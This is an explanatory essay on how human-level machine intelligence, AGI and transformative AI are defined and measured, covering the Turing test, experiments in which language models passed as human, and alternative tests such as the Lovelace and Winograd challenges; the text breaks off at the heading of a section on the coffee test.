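# Defining and measuring human-level machine intelligence: Turing test alternatives, HLMI and transformative AI

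## What a definition of human-level machine intelligence has to specify

Human-level machine intelligence, or human-level AI, loosely means machines that match people across a broad range of tasks. AI researchers answer surveys about when it will arrive, forecasters put probabilities on it, and several of the largest AI companies name something like it as their goal. Two people who expect exactly the same machines can still give dates decades apart, because they disagree about which of those machines would count as human-level.

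Narrow AI equals or beats people at a specific task, as a chess program does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it a few years later. People have since set its threshold in different places. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the name that surveys of AI researchers use for human-level AI, usually defined in terms of the work people do. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

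Forecasters need an operational definition of any of these, one that states what observation would show it is present. Alan Turing supplied the best-known example in 1950. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), he did this because the underlying concept was hard to define.

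### Why "human level" names no single point

Machines surpass people at different tasks at different times. They overtook people at arithmetic generations ago. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares benchmark results and puts AI above the expert baseline on a set of graduate-level science questions by December 2024, while robots still trailed people at household chores. The order does not match how hard people find the tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of models that, in 2024, could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Researchers call this profile jagged. The pace also varies. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), machines took close to 20 years to reach human level on benchmarks for handwriting and speech recognition, and about two years on more recent ones for language and reasoning.

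Putting a date on human-level machine intelligence requires a rule for what counts as reaching it. Suppose there were only three tasks, and machines overtook people at them in years 10, 20 and 40. The same machines would reach human level in year 20 under a rule that requires most tasks, and in year 40 under a rule that requires all of them.

If skills develop at different rates, then by the time a machine meets the stricter rule and matches people at every skill, it will be far better than people at many of them. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, therefore finds the phrase "human-level" misleading, because it suggests parity with people when the first machine to qualify would look extremely superhuman. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that surveys AI experts, considered a softer rule, under which a machine need only be competitive with a person overall, with some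 talents people lack and some gaps. The group found this rule hard to make precise, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might be superhuman. It therefore kept the requirement that the machine be at least as good as a person at each skill, but warned that the effects people predict from human-level AI may arrive before any machine meets that requirement.

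Some writers would rather drop the phrase "human-level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a fixed standard, since people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, way of adding up abilities or budget of resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human intelligence is itself a set of specialised skills and that there is no reason for the most capable machines to have the same set. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with a scenario in which a company unveils a new AI that fails two tasks, and the company explains that the system is human-level and that most people would fail them too.

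These objections are strong against the phrase "human-level machine intelligence" on its own, but much weaker against a definition that fills in the missing parts. Even if nobody has agreed on the tasks or the budget, a survey or a contract can stipulate them. The resulting threshold is a convention, but it is enough to settle a bet.

### The choices

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fuller list includes eight parameters.

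A definition of human-level machine intelligence has to specify which people the machine is compared with. Beating the median adult at translating Finnish takes almost no skill, because the median adult knows no Finnish, but beating the median Finnish translator is difficult. Two papers from Google DeepMind choose different comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a machine only with adults who already have the skill in question. The definition also has to specify a date for the comparison, because people become more capable as their technology improves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties AGI to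 the median person of today.

A definition must also specify which tasks count and what share of them a machine must master. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "most economically valuable work", which leaves open whether skills without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, count. Morris and colleagues require most cognitive tasks but decline to fix a percentage. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since no individual person performs consistently across all tasks. AI Impacts similarly argues that a few diners insisting on a human waiter should hardly delay the point at which AI counts as human-level. The method of combining scores also matters. A machine at the 99th percentile of people on nine abilities and the 20th on memory has an average percentile of 91, but it fails any rule that requires the median on every ability.

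A definition has to specify whether it includes physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed making coffee in a stranger's kitchen as a test, which requires a robot, but most definitions of AGI do not require one. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as something that adds to a system's generality, not as a requirement, partly because robotics seems to lag behind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) replies that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, so leaving them out is a judgment about which human abilities matter.

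A definition has to specify whether cost counts. AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that can do what a person does but costs ten billion dollars a year to run. It is human-level if cost is ignored, but far too expensive to replace an office clerk. The delay between reaching human level at any cost and reaching it at a clerk's salary could be long. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At exactly that rate, the machine's annual cost would take about nine years to fall to a salary of $50,000. Genewein and colleagues add that actual costs may fall more slowly, for instance if more advanced systems need much more computing power.

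A definition also has to specify whether the machine can have help from people or software. A system that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct qualifies only if the definition allows human help. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory, and Burnell and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, giving the same tools to the people it is compared with.

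A definition has to specify whether one system must do everything or whether several can do it together. A chess engine, a translation program and a tax program are each narrow AI, and together they do not make a general system, but an employer who only wants the work done has no reason to care. The LessWrong post *taboo human level intelligence* defends counting several systems together, arguing that the human brain is itself quite modular. Systems are also hard to count, since one model can run as millions of copies at once.

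A definition can require feasibility, meaning that a machine able to do the work could be built, or adoption, meaning that such machines are in use. Software that could prepare every tax return in a country would meet the first requirement but not the second if the tax office refused to accept it. Morris and colleagues take a position between the two. They require a demonstration that an actual system can do the tasks, but they don't require deployment, because that also depends on law and social acceptance.

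Finally, a definition has to specify who judges whether machines have met it. AI Impacts gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser and give slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. A panel of stylists would decide that the machines fall short of human level, even though customers have already chosen them. The judge's interests matter too. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both tasks and results, and Aguilera Briones likens a threshold written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a threshold may be sound, but outsiders have less reason to trust it.

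### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical "desk-work system" shows how these choices affect whether a system counts as human-level. It does 95% of the tasks in desk jobs better than the median worker in those jobs, and costs less than that worker. It passes for human in a short chat, but it has no physical abilities and few firms use it.

Under one simple rule, machines have reached human level once AI can do at least 90% of the tasks in desk jobs better than the median worker in those jobs. The desk-work system meets this rule. Each row below changes one part of the rule and keeps the rest.

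| Choice | Changed rule | Verdict on the desk-work system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Every task in desk jobs | No: it falls short on 5% of them |
| Physical work | 90% of the tasks in all jobs, manual ones included | No: it can do none of the manual ones |
| Adoption | AI actually does 90% of the desk tasks in the economy | No: few firms use it |
| Judge | Employers decide, by what they pay for | No, so far: few have bought it |
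| Reference human | The best worker in each job | No, unless it beats the best as well as the median |
| Unaided work | Nobody checks or corrects the output | No, if a person has to check it |
| One system or many | A single system does all the tasks | No, if it is forty programs behind one menu |
| Cost | No more expensive than the worker | Yes, but no for an equally able system at ten times the wage |

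The description of the desk-work system is not detailed enough to judge it on the reference human, unaided work or the number of systems. Real systems pose the same difficulty. Burnell and colleagues observe that developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems, and that the components may not be easy to separate.

Aguilera Briones tried a similar exercise on a claim that people do make, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he could certify the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under definitions that grade systems by level, score them on a battery of psychological abilities, or measure how efficiently they learn new skills. He could not reach a verdict under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labor. He chose the definitions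 and did the scoring himself, and nobody has repeated the exercise independently, so the exact pattern of results deserves little weight. The disagreement between definitions is easier to believe, since they measure different things.

### Behavior, ability, work and consequences

Definitions also differ in the kind of fact that would satisfy them. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* compiles definitions from 1947 to 2025 and sorts them by whether they concern human-like processes, generality, performance or impact. Most attempts at measurement no longer use definitions by process, such as the philosopher John Searle's idea of a program that literally has a mind, because scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine. A slightly different division is more useful for dating the arrival of human-level machine intelligence.

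Behavioral definitions depend on how a machine seems to the people who interact with it. They follow the model of Turing's game, which needs only a transcript and a judge as evidence. The desk-work system passes a short version of the game but might fail a longer interrogation by someone who knows where such systems make mistakes.

Under a definition by ability, testers measure what the machine can do across a range of tasks and compare the results with people's. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes this approach, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The desk-work system's record at the office is not enough to show whether it meets such a definition, because a system can be excellent at familiar office tasks and poor at learning new ones. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

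Definitions based on work use jobs instead of a battery of tests. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. OpenAI's charter and most wordings of HLMI take this approach. The desk-work system does well on such a measure, but its score depends on how much of a country's work is done at desks. This category also overlaps with definitions based on impact. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* lists the charter under both performance and impact, since machines that outperformed people at most paid work would presumably change a great deal else.

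Definitions by consequences specify a machine's effects on society rather than its abilities. TAI is the main example. The desk-work system does not yet qualify, because few firms use it and it has changed very little. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who set out the term TAI in 2016, meant it to allow for systems with far fewer human abilities, provided they changed society enough. The drawback is that a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution is observable only once it is under way, whereas testers can examine a machine before anyone relies on it.

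## The Turing test and what passing it showed

The Turing test is the oldest behavioral definition of machine intelligence, and researchers have now reported several machines that pass it. Whether passing shows that these machines are at human level depends on what the test measures.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with his game so that the answer would not depend on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think". Settling the question by common usage would take something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

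The game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, and they reply in type so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to pass for the woman. At the end, the interrogator says which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

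The machine's target is therefore the man's success rate at passing for a woman, and Turing gave no figure for it. Most later versions leave out the round with the man and the woman. In a three-party version, a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to identify the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right half the time, so the machine passes if judges pick it as the person about 50% of the time. In a two-party version, the judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is human.

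Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often mistake this forecast for a pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a prediction about the machines of a particular date, not the criterion for passing. A machine that fooled 30% of interrogators would fulfil the forecast, even though the other 70% had identified it correctly.

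*Who are you?* also describes an online game that shows the gap between the two standards. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Players who chatted with an LLM identified it correctly 60% of the time. The LLMs did better than Turing's 70% figure, although in shorter conversations than he had in mind. Players still recognized them more often than not.

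### Objections to the test

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass the test without any intelligence. His target was the idea that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. The argument has five steps:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
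2. A large team with enough time could, in principle, list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store this list. Whatever the interrogator typed, it would find a stored conversation that began the same way and print the next line.
4. Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but it would only be repeating what its programmers had thought of. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
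5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including those that physics rules out. One could amend the definition to require that the machine avoid this combinatorial explosion, but Block responds that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on the machine's inner workings. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes step 5. It argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processing,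 shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block's argument is a strong objection to defining intelligence by the Turing test, but a weaker one to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. Nobody can store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so a real machine that passed an hour of open questioning would have to do something other than look up replies. But Block points out that people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might pass with a much smaller store of replies and a few tricks.

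French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that any machine able to pass would be intelligent, but objects that the test would fail intelligent machines for not being like people. He starts from associations people are unaware of having. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just seen "bread", and they find "Flugly" a plausible name for a teddy bear but a poor one for a glamorous film star. French calls questions that draw on such associations "subcognitive".

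People acquire these associations by living in a human body and a particular culture, so French expects a machine without that experience to answer differently. An interrogator could put fifty or a hundred such questions to a sample of people in advance, and identify the human as the contestant whose answers were closer to the average. Banning subcognitive questions wouldn't help the machine, because questions that test analogy or categorisation draw on the same associations. French concludes that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He compares the test to one devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so a helicopter fails.

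*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) argues that a computer with no body can answer French's questions, and offers a simple algorithm that did so from the statistics of written text, where people's associations leave traces. This reply is stronger now because LLMs learn from far more text than Turney had. It undermines French's prediction that a machine without human experience must fail, but not his comparison with the seagull. A machine that learns to rate "Flugly" as people do has learned something about people that an intelligent machine might not need to know.

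A third complaint is that the test rewards deception and human error. The machine wins only when the interrogator believes something false. A machine that can multiply long numbers instantly has to hide it, and a spelling mistake may help it more than a correct answer. One defense is that Turing meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, so an honest machine that fails may still be intelligent. A better defense is that the deception itself takes skill. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, draw on two decades of research in which sociologists used the same game to test whether outsiders could pass as members of a group. Passing requires knowledge that members usually pick up over years, and Segersven and Henttonen count it as a form of expertise. But passing also depends on how good the judges are at spotting outsiders.

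### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest sponsored by Hugh Loebner, first took place in Boston in 1991. The organisers thought that no program of the time had any chance in free conversation, so they ran a limited version of the Turing test. Judges used terminals connected to either a program or a person. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Loebner required only that the contest take place every year and award a prize each time. The 1991 prize was worth $1,500, and he reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test.

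These conditions favored evasive programs. Someone had to win each year, however poor the entries were, so entrants only needed to fool the judges slightly better than their rivals did. They could easily write a program that dodged questions, while one that understood arbitrary questions was far beyond them. A program that tries to answer a question about current events risks a revealing mistake, but one that changes the subject may only seem rude or eccentric.

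Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to do this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist. In Block's description, ELIZA looks for keywords, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If it finds no keyword, it may return to something the user said earlier or fall back on a stock line. Psychiatrists often answer a question with a question, so these replies seem less odd than they would from anyone else. PC Therapist, which won the first Loebner contest, had a similar advantage. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a judge could take an irrelevant reply as a joke.

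### Jones and Bergen's experiments

A program may do well in a Turing test because it imitates people well or because the judges are easily fooled. To distinguish these explanations, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested ELIZA alongside two LLMs in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). If judges can identify ELIZA but not the LLMs, the LLMs must be doing something that ELIZA can't.

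Jones and Bergen kept ELIZA when they moved to a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's design. They released the first results in 2025 and the full paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a year later. The first study used 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the second used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assigned each participant at random to be an interrogator or a human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to chat with a human witness and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator chose which was the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason.

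The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation). One prompt told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as baselines.

In a third study, 205 new participants from Prolific had fifteen minutes instead of five, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the figures for all three studies.

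| System | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | Chosen as the human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73% of its rounds. They chose LLaMa with a persona in 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Guessing doesn't explain that result, because ELIZA would then have scored about 50% too, and interrogators identified it correctly more than three times out of four. Both models with personas therefore passed by the usual criterion, at least against ordinary judges in a short chat. Without personas, they did not pass but still fulfilled Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified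 them correctly only 64% and 62% of the time.

The gap between 36% and 73% is good evidence that the test was not measuring intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and ability to reason with either prompt, so the difference in score came from its manner. GPT-4o, which can write working software, did no better than a keyword program from the 1960s. Most interrogators made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to identify as human whichever witness made small typing errors, didn't know things or replied directly and informally. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

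The models without personas also knew they were in a Turing test, but they had no description of how to behave. This weakens an objection that a defender of the test could make, that the persona only explained the rules, just as the man in Turing's game knows he has to pass for a woman. Bergen's explanation for the persona's effect is that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. If so, the people who wrote the persona supplied part of the winning performance.

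### Longer conversations and better judges

Segersven and Henttonen tested whether a model could pass without that help. In May 2026 they ran a three-party test in Finnish, with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator. They gave the model the description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write its own prompt, rather than inventing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the person's answers. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish.

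Of the 36 judges, 17 gave a correct final verdict, 16 gave a wrong one and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen score this with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if the judges perform at chance. The ratio was 0.03, so the model passed by their preregistered criterion.

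That criterion was fairly easy to meet with so few games. The margin of error on the ratio is about plus or minus 0.33, so the data don't rule out that similar judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a machine at all. The result suggests that a model can now write its own persona and pass as human in a smaller language, but it is weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's. Segersven and Henttonen also cite Temtsin and colleagues (2025), who tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely and found that the machine did not pass, though they tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model.

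More time alone does not seem to help judges much. LLaMa did equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 (59% against 73%), but they are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read group discussions and picked out the human one 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. However, these participants could only read, and a longer test should help an interrogator who uses the time to check earlier answers or follow up a weak one.

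The choice of questions probably matters more. The Finnish judges made 178 judgments, one after each pair of answers. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, the ratio was −0.35, so they would have done better by reversing their verdicts. It was 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they looked for known limits and habits of LLMs. The last figure comes from only 24 judgments and falls just short of statistical significance. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the model's success came from judges relying on the wrong cues, which training might correct.

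Using expert judges would be a natural next step, and Dolan lists computer scientists among the groups researchers might try. In the closest existing test, Segersven and Arminen (2025) used rock climbers as the experts. They found that the LLM knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits French's view that experience leaves traces an interrogator can find. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) repeated his claim that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous test. The recent passes don't settle that claim, because the interrogators in San Diego and Finland chose their own questions and did not compare the answers with those of a sample polled in advance.

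Images and sound would make imitation harder again. An interrogator could listen for a badly timed laugh, or hold an object up to a camera and ask about it, and a robotic version would add a body. Forecasting questions that use a Turing test have to specify these conditions in advance, because the same model can pass under some and fail under others.

Each of these changes gives the interrogator more ways to notice that a machine differs from a person, but none helps the interrogator decide whether the difference matters. Translating a sentence into forty languages on request would expose a machine at least as quickly as missing a joke. The desk-work system might fail a two-hour interrogation because it knew too much tax law, but an employer would still want it to prepare tax returns.

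## Task tests proposed in place of the Turing test

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the Turing test. Some keep the judge but make the comparison harder to fake. Others replace imitation with a task that people can do and that, according to the proposer, a machine would need broad intelligence to do.

### The Total Turing Test

*Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) proposes a Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot that must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people. Observers must be unable to tell its performance from a person's. The test goes beyond typed conversation because people also recognise, handle and describe the objects around them. The robot's appearance doesn't matter, and it doesn't have to match Einstein, since almost everyone would fail that standard.

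Part of Harnad's case for adding a body is about how words get their meaning. A person who tried to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language would never learn what any word meant, because every definition would consist of more unknown words. Harnad thinks a machine that has experienced only text would be in the same position. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. His solution is to connect some words directly to objects that the robot can pick out with its senses.

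Harnad also wanted a test that could withstand Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines a computer that converses in written Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the symbols. He could follow the same rules by hand and give the same replies without understanding any Chinese, so following the rules can't be enough for understanding. Harnad accepts this argument against a machine that only exchanges text, but not against a robot. To repeat the thought experiment with a robot that can see, Searle would have to do everything the robot does. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them, and if he only receives the camera's output as symbols, he is leaving part of the robot's work to the camera.

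Harnad doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities. LLMs with no body have now passed for human in chats of up to 100 minutes, which counts against his view, although he had in mind a correspondence that could last a lifetime. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found the proposal inconsistent because Harnad holds that no behavioral test gives even probable grounds for attributing thought to a machine, which leaves it unclear what a more demanding behavioral test would add. This problem is less serious if the test is meant to show whether machines can do what people do rather than whether they have minds.

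For that more modest purpose, the main drawback of the Total Turing Test is its difficulty. French considers even the typed version too hard, and compares it to testing people's strength with a 25-tonne rock, which nobody can lift. No robot is close to passing the Total Turing Test, and a failure would reveal little about how far the robot was from passing. *My Robot is Smarter than Your Robot* (2012) proposes a version that researchers could run. An interrogator compares a robot's behavior on a given task with that of a person who operates a robot remotely and receives the same sensor data.

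### The Feigenbaum test

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum thought that the Turing test combined too many abilities into one verdict. A machine with Einstein's gift for physics but a poor grasp of ordinary language would fail. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he therefore proposed testing the quality of a machine's reasoning separately from the breadth of its knowledge.

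The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer plays against a member of the US National Academies, the country's elite scientific bodies. Another member from the same field questions both players without knowing which is which, and can set problems or ask for explanations and theories. The organisers may restrict the conversation to the field's technical jargon so that everyday language doesn't decide the result. The machine passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably identify the human.

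This pass mark is lower than it sounds, because a machine indistinguishable from a leading computer scientist would pass even if the astrophysicist and the biologist identified it at once. A machine could also fail by being too good. Feigenbaum notes that judges would easily spot an "ultraintelligent" computer, because it would offer theories no person had yet reached. Asking judges to choose the better scientist would avoid this problem, but the game would no longer be a version of Turing's.

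AI has since overtaken experts on written science questions, but that isn't equivalent to passing Feigenbaum's test. His judges would ask a candidate to defend an answer or apply it to a new case, and a fixed exam doesn't allow that.

### The Lovelace tests

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in 2001. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

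1. It produces something, such as a story.
2. It could repeat the process, so the result is not a hardware fluke.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the result.

According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), they wanted to avoid the weakness that Searle's argument had exposed in the Turing test.

Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could, with enough time, explain its output. The test's third condition, that the designer can't explain the output, is ambiguous for LLMs. Their developers can explain how they trained a model but usually can't say why it produced a particular sentence. No LLM passes if the general explanation is enough, but nearly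 every LLM, including very poor ones, passes if the designer has to account for the particular sentence.

Riedl replaced the designer's explanation with a set of constraints. A human evaluator chooses a type of creative work and any requirements that can be put into words. His example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with help from a talking cat. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets every requirement. The work doesn't have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could manage. Because the evaluator sets the task, a program can't pass by changing the subject, a tactic that Loebner Prize entrants used.

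To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in every round until the machine fails. Suppose three evaluators see a machine fail for the first time in rounds 4, 6 and 8. It has passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, an average of 5. (Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula averages the failed rounds and would give 6.)

Riedl thought that no story generator of 2014 could pass, because most needed a description of the story's world in advance. A popular chatbot can now write the talking-cat story in seconds. That doesn't show how many constraints it could handle, and *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that finding out takes a lot of human labor. Riedl set no score at which a machine counts as intelligent, so his test can compare machines but can't date the arrival of human-level AI.

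### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to be simple to mark and hard to pass by evasion. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, developed the challenge with Levesque.

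A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The machine has to say what is too large, or too small. People see at once that the trophy is too large in one sentence and the suitcase too small in the other. Levesque's argument that a machine would need common sense to do the same works by ruling out the alternatives:

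1. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, because "it" could refer to either noun in both sentences.
2. Rules about position don't help. A program that always picks the nearest noun gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets one right and the other wrong.
3. The adjective alone doesn't help, because trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. Levesque's rules exclude a pair like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant.
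4. Word association shouldn't help either. The rules exclude a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
5. What seems to remain is knowledge of the world. An object fails to fit in a container when the object is too large or the container is too small.

The organisers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that guesses will score about 50%. People score around 95%.

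### How language models solved the schemas

Machines made little progress for several years. In 2016 six systems entered the only contest, which began with 60 pronoun problems in a looser format than the original schemas. The best scored 58%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original schemas scored 57.1% in 2018. By May 2019 a system had reached 72.5%, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

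The successful systems were language models that developers had trained further on pronoun problems. Testers can replace "it" in the trophy sentence with each noun in turn and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the rest of the sentence, without giving the model any rules about containers.

Some schemas turned out to be easier than Levesque intended. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study that found 37 of the 273 standard sentences solvable by simple association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The association helps here because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. But these sentences alone can't explain the high scores, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

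Leaked test items are another part of the explanation. Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour, so the collection stayed small. It had also been online for years when developers gathered text from the web to train their models. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection of training text contains 58.2% of the schemas and another contains about 30%. It also cites a study in which accuracy fell significantly when researchers minimised the overlap.

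WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, was meant to remove these weaknesses. Paid crowd workers wrote the sentences, an algorithm filtered out those with statistical giveaways, and the answers to the test set were kept private. The best model at first scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

Gevers and colleagues tested whether such scores hold up when the wording changes. They rewrote sentences from WinoGrande so that the missing word came at the end, and tested ten models from three families. All ten did worse. The largest LLaMA 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, which is a large drop when guessing gives 50%. Memorisation had little effect, perhaps because very few of these sentences had appeared online. The models' understanding was probably less fragile than these results suggest, because the rewriting also changed the scoring. The researchers compared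 the probabilities of the words after the gap in the original format, but of the two answers themselves in the new one. The models were also much weaker than today's.

Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They blamed the assumption that if people use common sense to solve a problem, machines must too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Others had suggested making systems explain their answers, but the organisers saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

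Their conclusion is sound as a judgment on the test, but it doesn't show that language models lack common sense. A model that has learned how people write about trophies and suitcases may also have learned something about size, though a score on pronoun problems can't measure how much. Some forecasting questions still use the test as a condition.

### The coffee test

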